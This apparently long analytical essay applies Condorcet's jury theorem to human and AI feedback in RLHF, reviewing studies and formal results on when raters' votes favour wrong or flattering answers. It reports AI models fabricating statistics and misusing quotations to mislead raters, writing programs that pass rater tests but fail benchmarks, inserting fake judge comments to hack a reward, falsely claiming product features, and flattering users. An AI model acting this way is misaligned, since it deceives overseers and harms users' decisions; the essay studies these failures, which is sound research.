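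An overall error rate above one half is harder to explain than a high false positive rate. If half of the answers are correct, a rater who approves everything still has a competence of 0.5, so raters do worse only if they approve wrong answers more often than correct ones. In the general setting, about half of the answers were correct, which implies that raters approved roughly 74 per cent of the correct answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, and so could hardly tell them apart. If half were also correct in the task-specific setting, raters approved about 48 per cent of the correct answers and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the false positive rates leave out some of the wrong answers.

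Raters could say they were unsure, which the researchers counted as rejecting the answer. This gave raters credit for spotting a wrong answer when they were only unsure about it, so the false positive rates may be too low. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, counting "unsure" as a rejection is correct about half the time, so it probably doesn't explain an error rate of 58.5 per cent.

Chance is a more serious worry. The 58.5 per cent error rate comes from 250 questions, so its standard error is at least 3 percentage points. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because the researchers sampled some kinds of question more heavily and then reweighted the results. The error rate is therefore only two or three standard errors above one half. Each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions, but of the two for reading, one is more than three standard errors above one half and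 the other more than four.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters cannot account for the rise. The raters also did not try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

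### What larger panels would have decided

Condorcet's formula shows what would happen to a majority vote if every rater had the measured competence on every question. For reading with the task-specific reward, the figures are:

| Number of raters | Chance of a correct majority before training (competence 0.571) | Chance of a correct majority after training (competence 0.415) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.415 |
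| 3 | 0.606 | 0.374 |
| 11 | 0.686 | 0.281 |
| 101 | about 0.93 | about 0.04 |

Training lowered a single rater's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but it would lower the accuracy of a panel of 101 raters by almost 90 percentage points.

This is an illustration, not a prediction, because 0.415 is a pooled average over questions and raters, and competence surely varied between questions. The share of questions that a very large panel gets right can be at most about twice that average, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 83 per cent. If the sample is representative, at least 17 per cent of the questions were therefore misleading. Among the wrong answers, the same calculation gives a misleading share of at least 30 per cent with the task-specific reward and at least 40 per cent with the general one.

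The study has far too few verdicts per answer to identify those questions. Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of human evaluation, enough for little more than one verdict on each answer at about three minutes per reading answer and nine per program.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

The untrained model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. Some switched from defending one option to defending the other, and others cited invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up statistics on their economic benefits. One rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

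The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Raters can catch an invented quotation by checking it against the passage, but this check doesn't reveal that a real quotation has been taken out of context. Other arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Raters approved more of the wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained than before.

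Invented evidence, unlike a pleasant layout or an assertive tone, gives the rater a reason to believe the wrong answer. As with the misleading security footage, a rater who weighs the argument carefully is more likely to accept it unless he also checks it against the passage.

The wrong programs misled raters in a different way, and many passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater tried. It was also clearly divided into parts, so raters could find the faulty one. The trained model's programs tended to have fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also contained fewer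 of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

This is consistent with the reward, which only required a program to pass two simple tests. Adding raters who all try similar tests would do little to expose such programs. A single failed test proves a program wrong, so a developer would do better to collect the raters' tests than to count their votes.

### The passages that the training left out

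Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on this work. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar result, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped. But they noticed that the trained models gave the same letter almost every time. About 98 per cent of the answers were A in some runs and B in others. Even before training, the model chose B on 88.5 per cent of questions.

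They traced the problem to truncated passages. The code kept fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the truncated passages with the full ones, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the truncated examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could do little better than guess on those questions, whatever the reward.

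The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. Training could raise the reward by making arguments sound better, but hardly by making them true. Chandna and colleagues regard these as major bugs that a developer would fix, and object that the paper does not mention them. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, which did include part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

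The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to follow, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

### What changed in the rerun

For the reading task with the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the trained model and the reward model. To fit the longer texts, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49 per cent before training to 72 per cent afterwards. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50 per cent.

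Some of this improvement may come from learning the answer format. According to an appendix, accuracy rose from 36 to 70 per cent during training, and early on the model sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer. The new instructions also identified for the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. This makes invented quotations easy to catch, and few ordinary raters have such help.

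Chandna and colleagues then went back to the shortened passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the model clearly needed the full passage to learn. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. This weakens the critics' claim that the two flaws entirely explain the pattern, although it also suggests that the original result is fragile. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team could not do enough runs to test every change separately.

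The repaired model still answered 28 per cent of the questions wrongly. The rerun did not repeat the human study, so it does not show how often raters would approve those answers. A model's remaining errors can become harder to spot even as its accuracy improves.

### The reply and what remains of the result

The critique first appeared on an online forum in December 2025, with a reply from the original authors. They say they limited the information by design, because real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. They add that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

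The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair, since three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens. But a rater who doubts a quotation can look for it in the passage, and the reward model could not. Judges in the earlier experiments that the authors cite also had other help judging whether an argument was correct. The original paper presents its training as a standard procedure, but most developers would try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about.

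The critique therefore undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this effect, and it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to what other developers should expect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead of imitated approval, false positive rates rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, but it does not show that an ordinary reward model would be equally flawed.

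The dispute over training does not affect the raters' verdicts. The raters had the full passage, which the reward model did not, and the gold labels did not depend on how the model was trained. Screened, paid raters with three minutes per question misjudged 58.5 per cent of these answers. For the jury theorem, this is evidence that a set of answers can push competence below one half. The disputed training is little evidence of how often developers produce such answers.

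Other experiments found that people paid for accuracy can fall for wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk quiz-takers into a particular answer. Their accuracy fell when it argued for a wrong one, and it persuaded them more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned money for each correct judgment of AI answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers came with one kind of explanation, participants accepted a very high number of the wrong ones.

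*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) comes closer to Wen and colleagues' experiment because it trained a model to persuade, rewarding it for wrong solutions that a checking model would accept. The errors became more localised and harder for people to find in limited time. However, the researchers wanted this model to mislead.

### When the judge lacks the facts, and when it has them

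Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case where the judge naturally has less information than the model. A shopping chatbot knew each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. During training, another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation. Ratings rose, but customers increasingly bought products that did not meet their needs. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Unlike the reading model, this chatbot had the facts it needed to answer truthfully.

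The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. They scored each purchase from −1 (the product failed the buyer's requirement) to 1 (it was the cheapest product that met the requirement). Buying nothing scored 0. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after finding out what they had bought.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Average purchase score | Regretted the purchase |
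|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave both chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one served them much worse. More such ratings would only have measured more precisely how satisfied people felt before they knew the outcome. Liang and colleagues show that a model can learn to mislead when its judge lacks the facts, even if the model has them. But the training used simulated ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that real customers' ratings would have had the same effect.

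An AI judge with all the relevant information can also fail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw each problem in full and could solve about two thirds of them on its own. As training continued, reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The problem was much smaller when they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions and showed the judge those criticisms.

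People would probably not fall for a fake verdict in the middle of a solution, so the result doesn't transfer directly to human raters. But it does show that training on approval can go wrong for reasons other than missing information. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge vote eight times on each solution and used the average as the reward. Averaging smoothed out random differences between the votes, but the same tricks worked on all eight.

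## Flattering answers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users' ratings of replies to themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were rating replies to their own messages, so they had a personal stake, unlike the crowdworkers in the misconception test.

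### How the update reached users

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

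OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A modest change in weights can remove that check. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI's explanation is tentative. It says that user feedback likely amplified the sycophancy, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory did so generally.

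The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with other users'. Those results also seemed favourable. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

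OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than these impressions and began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Many users and a few testers

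The episode resembles what Condorcet warned about in large assemblies. The users' signals favoured release, a few experienced people had doubts, and OpenAI later called its decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was probably large enough, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and even one in ten thousand would have been 50,000 people. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same decision.

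But the testers had not reached the correct verdict either, as they only vaguely sensed a problem and could not identify it. The offline tests missed it too, so users' approval was not the only evidence that misled the company. OpenAI also lists user feedback among the signals it was watching when it recognised the problem after release. Users may have liked flattering replies at first and tired of them after a few days, which would fit the company's earlier explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

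OpenAI published no approval rates and no breakdown by type of conversation, so its account is not enough to tell whether competence fell below one half. If the new version had won 52 per cent of side-by-side comparisons overall, it might have been slightly better everywhere, or it might have been no different in 95 per cent of conversations and won 90 per cent of comparisons in the other 5 per cent, where it flattered the user.

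### How people rate flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested flattery directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

The first two experiments used four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a critical one that made the same arguments as a human commenter. The supportive replies came from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, so this flattery predates the withdrawn update.

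In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | First imagined conflict (804 people) | Second imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
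|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, making amends or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. Making the reply warmer did not change these effects on judgment. Telling participants that a person had written the reply did not change them either, although participants then rated it more highly.

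Participants called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026) suggests that neutral, academic wording helps hide the flattery. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's reply called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

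Each participant rated only one reply, so no one compared two replies directly, but the published margins of error allow a rough estimate of how such comparisons would have turned out. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, one person's rating of the flattering reply would be higher than another person's rating of the critical reply about 60 per cent of the time in each experiment. For the imagined conflicts, with Reddit's verdict as the gold label, that corresponds to a competence of about 0.40. Averaging more ratings would put the flattering model ahead more often. In the third experiment, it would score higher about 59 per cent of the time with one rating of each model, 88 per cent with 25 and 99 per cent with 100.

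Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being condemned rather than the appeal of flattery. They had no neutral condition, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. The third experiment also has no gold label, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants who became surer they were in the right may have been correct.

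### Whether more flattery wins more approval

Later experiments also tested a chatbot with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.76 out of 5 with the version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 4.41 with the version given no special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy.

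In a separate test that repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers, the accuracy-focused version gave correct final answers 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. People rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain could not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone when it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

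Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people can dislike extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or divide it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. They rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

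The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted it would push them apart. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of this benefit, but did not leave people clearly further apart than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice only with critical advice, so they could not show that flattering advice was worse than none.

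The results are compatible if people want some validation and ordinary models already give them about enough. People may also want more validation in a quarrel, where their own conduct is at issue, than when making investment decisions. Either way, users would rate a model lower if it became much franker, but would not necessarily keep rating it higher as it became more flattering.

Sycophancy's effect on people's beliefs also varies with the task. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule behind number sequences. An ordinary chatbot hindered them about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses, and both made them more confident. By contrast, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that sycophancy in voice conversations affected people's experience but not their opinions.

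### Authors and independent raters

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training on these ratings therefore makes a model more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgments would. They distinguish two reasons a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user. The reply may seem kinder, which could sway any rater, or the rater may share the user's belief, which is much more likely if the rater is the user.

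An example shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a misconception, and that raters who hold it choose the correction 30 per cent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 70 per cent of the time. Independent raters drawn from the whole population then have an average competence of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and a majority of 101 would be right about 95 per cent of the time. But the users who state the misconception in a prompt are the people who hold it, so their competence is 0.30, and a majority of 101 of them would almost never be right.

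A developer may train on the ratings of thousands of users who share the same false belief, even though no single prompt gets 101 ratings from its author. Independent raters would avoid the problem here only because most people don't hold that belief. If 80 per cent of people held it, independent raters would have an average competence of 0.38, and their majority would usually be wrong too.

Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence is indirect. In the misconception test, independent crowdworkers usually chose the correction, while Chatbot Arena's voters, who rated replies to their own messages, slightly more than half the time chose the reply that wrongly agreed. That fits the conjecture, but the two studies used very different replies and topics. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised quality ratings less when people discussed their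 own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. That seems to count against the conjecture, but the people discussing their own conflicts had a live conversation, while the others read a single written reply. The people imagining a conflict were also asked to take the user's side of it, so they were not independent either.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could collect prompts that contain false beliefs, show the same two replies to each prompt's author and to several strangers, and compare how often each group chose the one that corrected the false belief. Asking the strangers whether they shared the belief would help separate the two explanations.

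### Satisfaction is not a verdict

A user who gives a comforting reply a thumbs-up isn't asked whether it is true, and may be accurately reporting that it was comforting. On this view, GPT-4o's users were not incompetent, and OpenAI made the mistake of treating their satisfaction as evidence about something else.

This is a fair defence of the users, but it does not make the vote reliable, because Condorcet's formula depends only on how often votes match the correct verdict, whatever the voters had in mind. If satisfied users approve the worse reply 60 per cent of the time, a developer who counts their clicks as votes for the better reply has raters with a competence of 0.40. Competence depends on the question being asked, so a click that reliably answers one question can mislead on another.

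The defence also doesn't cover everything that participants got wrong in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Participants rated the flattering adviser as more capable and reliable, and as having more integrity. In the second experiment, those who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its flattery. If people cannot tell flattering advice from impartial advice, asking "was it impartial?" instead of "did you like it?" may not help much.

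An immediate rating is also not always a good measure of satisfaction. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers lowered their ratings sharply after learning what they had bought. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar change among some ChatGPT users, who lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise for it was flattery. Others valued the validation and felt it had helped them.

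Thumbs data rarely show which of these reactions a user would eventually have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines such ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that each rating covers a whole conversation and that there is no record of how the user would have rated a different reply. A thumbs-up for flattery therefore doesn't show that the user would have rejected frank advice. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found a gap between what people say they want from AI and what sycophantic AI provides.

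### The correct verdict in a quarrel

All of this assumes that some advice is better than other advice. Researchers can check a false claim about vaccines against the evidence, but Cheng and colleagues used the top comment on Reddit as a proxy for the truth about a quarrel between flatmates. This is close to a substitute that Shapley and Grofman mentioned, which defines the correct answer as the majority view of a very large population. The commenters had the advantage of having no stake in the quarrel, but they had heard only one side and may share the norms of a particular community.

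Shaoshuai Meng objected in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that such commenters may be a poor standard because people are often sycophantic in social life. A friend might well have taken the user's side. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They defend their baseline as suitable for the neutral outsider, and report similar results when crowdworkers gave the verdicts.

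Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would do so about half the time. Because the test included no posts whose writers Reddit users had cleared, it cannot show whether the models favour the user or just judge poorly. The study's other data are better evidence that models favour the user, because they endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did in response to general requests for advice.

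Flattery can also affect a user's later opinion of a reply, so that opinion may not be a better standard. For example, someone persuaded that an apology is unnecessary may never find out how the other person would have responded to one.

Checking a model's replies for consistency can reveal some errors even when we don't know who was right. Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 conflicts from both sides. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini told both narrators that they were not at fault in 25 per cent of the conflicts, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63 per cent. Both replies can be right if neither person is to blame, but otherwise at least one is wrong. If each narrator rated only the reply to their own account, both might click thumbs-up, and the ratings would not reveal the contradiction.

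## What a reward model learns from votes that lean the wrong way

Developers usually fit a reward model to thousands of comparisons at once, rather than settling each comparison by a large majority vote. If most raters lean towards agreeable answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training a language model on the scores can strengthen the bias. How much it grows depends mainly on how heavily the developer trains on the scores, not on how many people voted.

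### Fitting scores to biased votes

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does for its ranking, but with a score r for each answer in place of a strength for each AI model:

chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z = σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Training fits the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For a single pair of answers, these scores reproduce the observed split. If raters choose the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores centres on the log odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. With 100 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20, so the right answer occasionally comes out ahead by luck. With 10,000 votes, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the gap still centres on 0.41 in the wrong direction.

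A majority of 101 raters with competence 0.4 picks the wrong answer about 98 times in 100, whereas scores fitted to the individual votes preserve the 60–40 split however many people vote. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects first take a majority vote on each pair and treat the minority's votes as noise. With five raters per pair, this turns a 60–40 split into about 68–32 and widens the gap between the fitted scores from 0.41 to 0.77. On questions where raters are competent, the same step widens the gap in favour of the right answer.

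When a prompt has more than two answers, the fitted scores can contradict the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer to the same prompt. At the best fit, the scores predict the right average win rate for every answer, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

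Suppose the answers are a blunt correction, a warm reply that agrees with the user's mistake, and a rambling evasion. Raters prefer the correction to the warm reply 55 per cent of the time and to the evasion 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer the warm reply to the evasion 95 per cent of the time. The correction wins both of its majority votes, but its Borda count is 0.575 and the warm reply's is 0.70. The reward model therefore scores the warm reply above the correction, even though the raters' competence on that pair is above one half. If the developer had taken a majority vote among many raters on each pair before training, the correction would have scored highest.

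The scores also don't show who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore scores that information lower for everyone, including the students who need it. These raters judged their own needs correctly, but their votes are a poor guide to what other students should read.

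Real reward models generalise from features that many answers share rather than fitting each pair separately, and this can make a bias worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that a reward model may turn a modest correlation in its training labels into a stronger preference.

### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out how a bias in the votes changes a trained model's behaviour. They start from the usual training goal, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the model as it was before preference training (the untrained model, for short). The ideal solution to that problem is

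new chance of reply y = old chance of y × e^(s·r(y)) / Z.

Here s is the strength of optimisation, and Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the untrained model's replies, which makes the new chances add up to 1. Each reply's chance grows or shrinks according to its score, and a larger s exaggerates the differences. Real training only approximates this solution.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the belief and 0 for a reply that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues proved that

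change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the untrained model's replies. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights e^(s·r). The formula can also be written

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the untrained model's agreement rate, m₁ is the average weight of its agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average weight of its correcting replies. The sign depends only on m₁ − m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model that never agrees with the false belief gives training nothing to amplify.

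When s is small, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average scores. The condition for amplification is then a positive mean reward gap, meaning that agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections.

Shapira and colleagues' bias statistic is the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. The average covers every pair of such replies, weighted by how often the untrained model would produce the pair. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for each pair equal the difference in scores, so the bias statistic equals the mean reward gap. Under weak optimisation, a positive statistic therefore means that training makes the model more sycophantic.

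Real votes never follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which the bias statistic is positive (0.32) but the mean reward gap is slightly negative (−0.07). They also proved a limit on how far the two can differ. If all vote shares and predicted shares lie between 20 and 80 per cent, a 60–40 lean towards agreement still produces a positive gap if the predicted shares are off by less than about 6 percentage points on average.

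Suppose raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 in every such pair and the untrained model agrees half the time. If all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another, the two scores differ by ln 1.5. Training at strength s then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 raised to the power s, so at strength 5 the trained model agrees 1.5⁵/(1 + 1.5⁵) = 88 per cent of the time. The table also gives results for untrained models that agree less often.

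| Optimisation strength | Untrained model agrees 50% of the time | Untrained model agrees 10% of the time | Untrained model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

In the first column, stronger optimisation amplifies the raters' lean, as adding raters does in a majority vote. At strength 5, the model gives the wrong reply about as often as a majority of 35 raters with competence 0.4 would choose it. If raters instead preferred the correction 60 to 40, the same optimisation would reduce agreement from 50 to 12 per cent. The other columns show why the starting point matters, and Yang and colleagues found that models were already quite sycophantic before preference training. The strength values are illustrative, because their effect depends on the scale of the scores.

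Best-of-N selection can amplify the bias even more. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar covariance formula for it, in which the weight depends on a reply's rank among the untrained model's replies, not on its score. In the simple example, every agreeing reply outranks every correction, so a correction is selected only if none of the N replies agrees. With N = 5, the selected reply agrees 97 per cent of the time. The result would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 51 to 49, provided there were enough votes for agreeing replies to score higher than corrections. More votes do harm here, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, because they make the wrong kind of reply more likely to rank first.

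### Why the strength of a preference matters

The bias statistic depends on how lopsided each comparison is, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1 per cent of the time in the rest. They choose it in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, and large panels voting by majority would choose it in 90 per cent of the pairs. But the average log odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The learned reward therefore favours correction on average, because the few pairs in which raters almost always reject the agreeing reply outweigh the many in which they narrowly prefer it.

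Even so, training may not make the model more truthful. The lopsided pairs could arise because a tenth of the agreeing replies are dreadful and raters almost always reject them. Training then soon eliminates the dreadful replies and favours the other agreeing ones, which still score higher than the corrections. Agreement falls only while the strength is below about 0.1, and only slightly. At strength 5, a model that began by agreeing half the time agrees 87 per cent of the time.

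Alternatively, a tenth of the corrections could be superb. The vote shares, majority verdicts and average log odds would be the same as before, but at strength 5 the model would almost never agree with the false belief, because training would concentrate its replies on the superb corrections. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example, in which a few very highly scored corrections reverse the effect of training as its strength increases. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring replies of each kind matter more than the average vote. Even a few corrections that raters find excellent can therefore help a developer, if the model can already produce them.

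### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement by reusing two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer; in the other, the user challenges an answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

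On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the remaining prompts, corrective replies scored higher on average, so training on the reward should have made the model less sycophantic there.

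Best-of-N selection confirmed this. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the mean reward gap and had a different language model write new replies. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on prompts with a negative one. This second model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

The 30 to 40 per cent figure is not a count of misleading questions, because a reward model can make mistakes its raters would not have made, and these reward models were small and fairly old. The two sets of instructions may also have produced replies in different styles. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some agreeing replies may have scored higher because they sounded encouraging. A few prompts hardly contain a misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour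 and suggests blue.

Newer reward models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *One Bias After Another* describes a stricter test, limited to questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, four recent reward models favoured that answer on 24, 31, 43 and 58 per cent of questions, and an older one did so on 63 per cent. The model with the 58 per cent rate also favoured the user's answer 99.6 per cent of the time when it was correct, so it seems to have weighted the user's opinion heavily whether or not the opinion was right.

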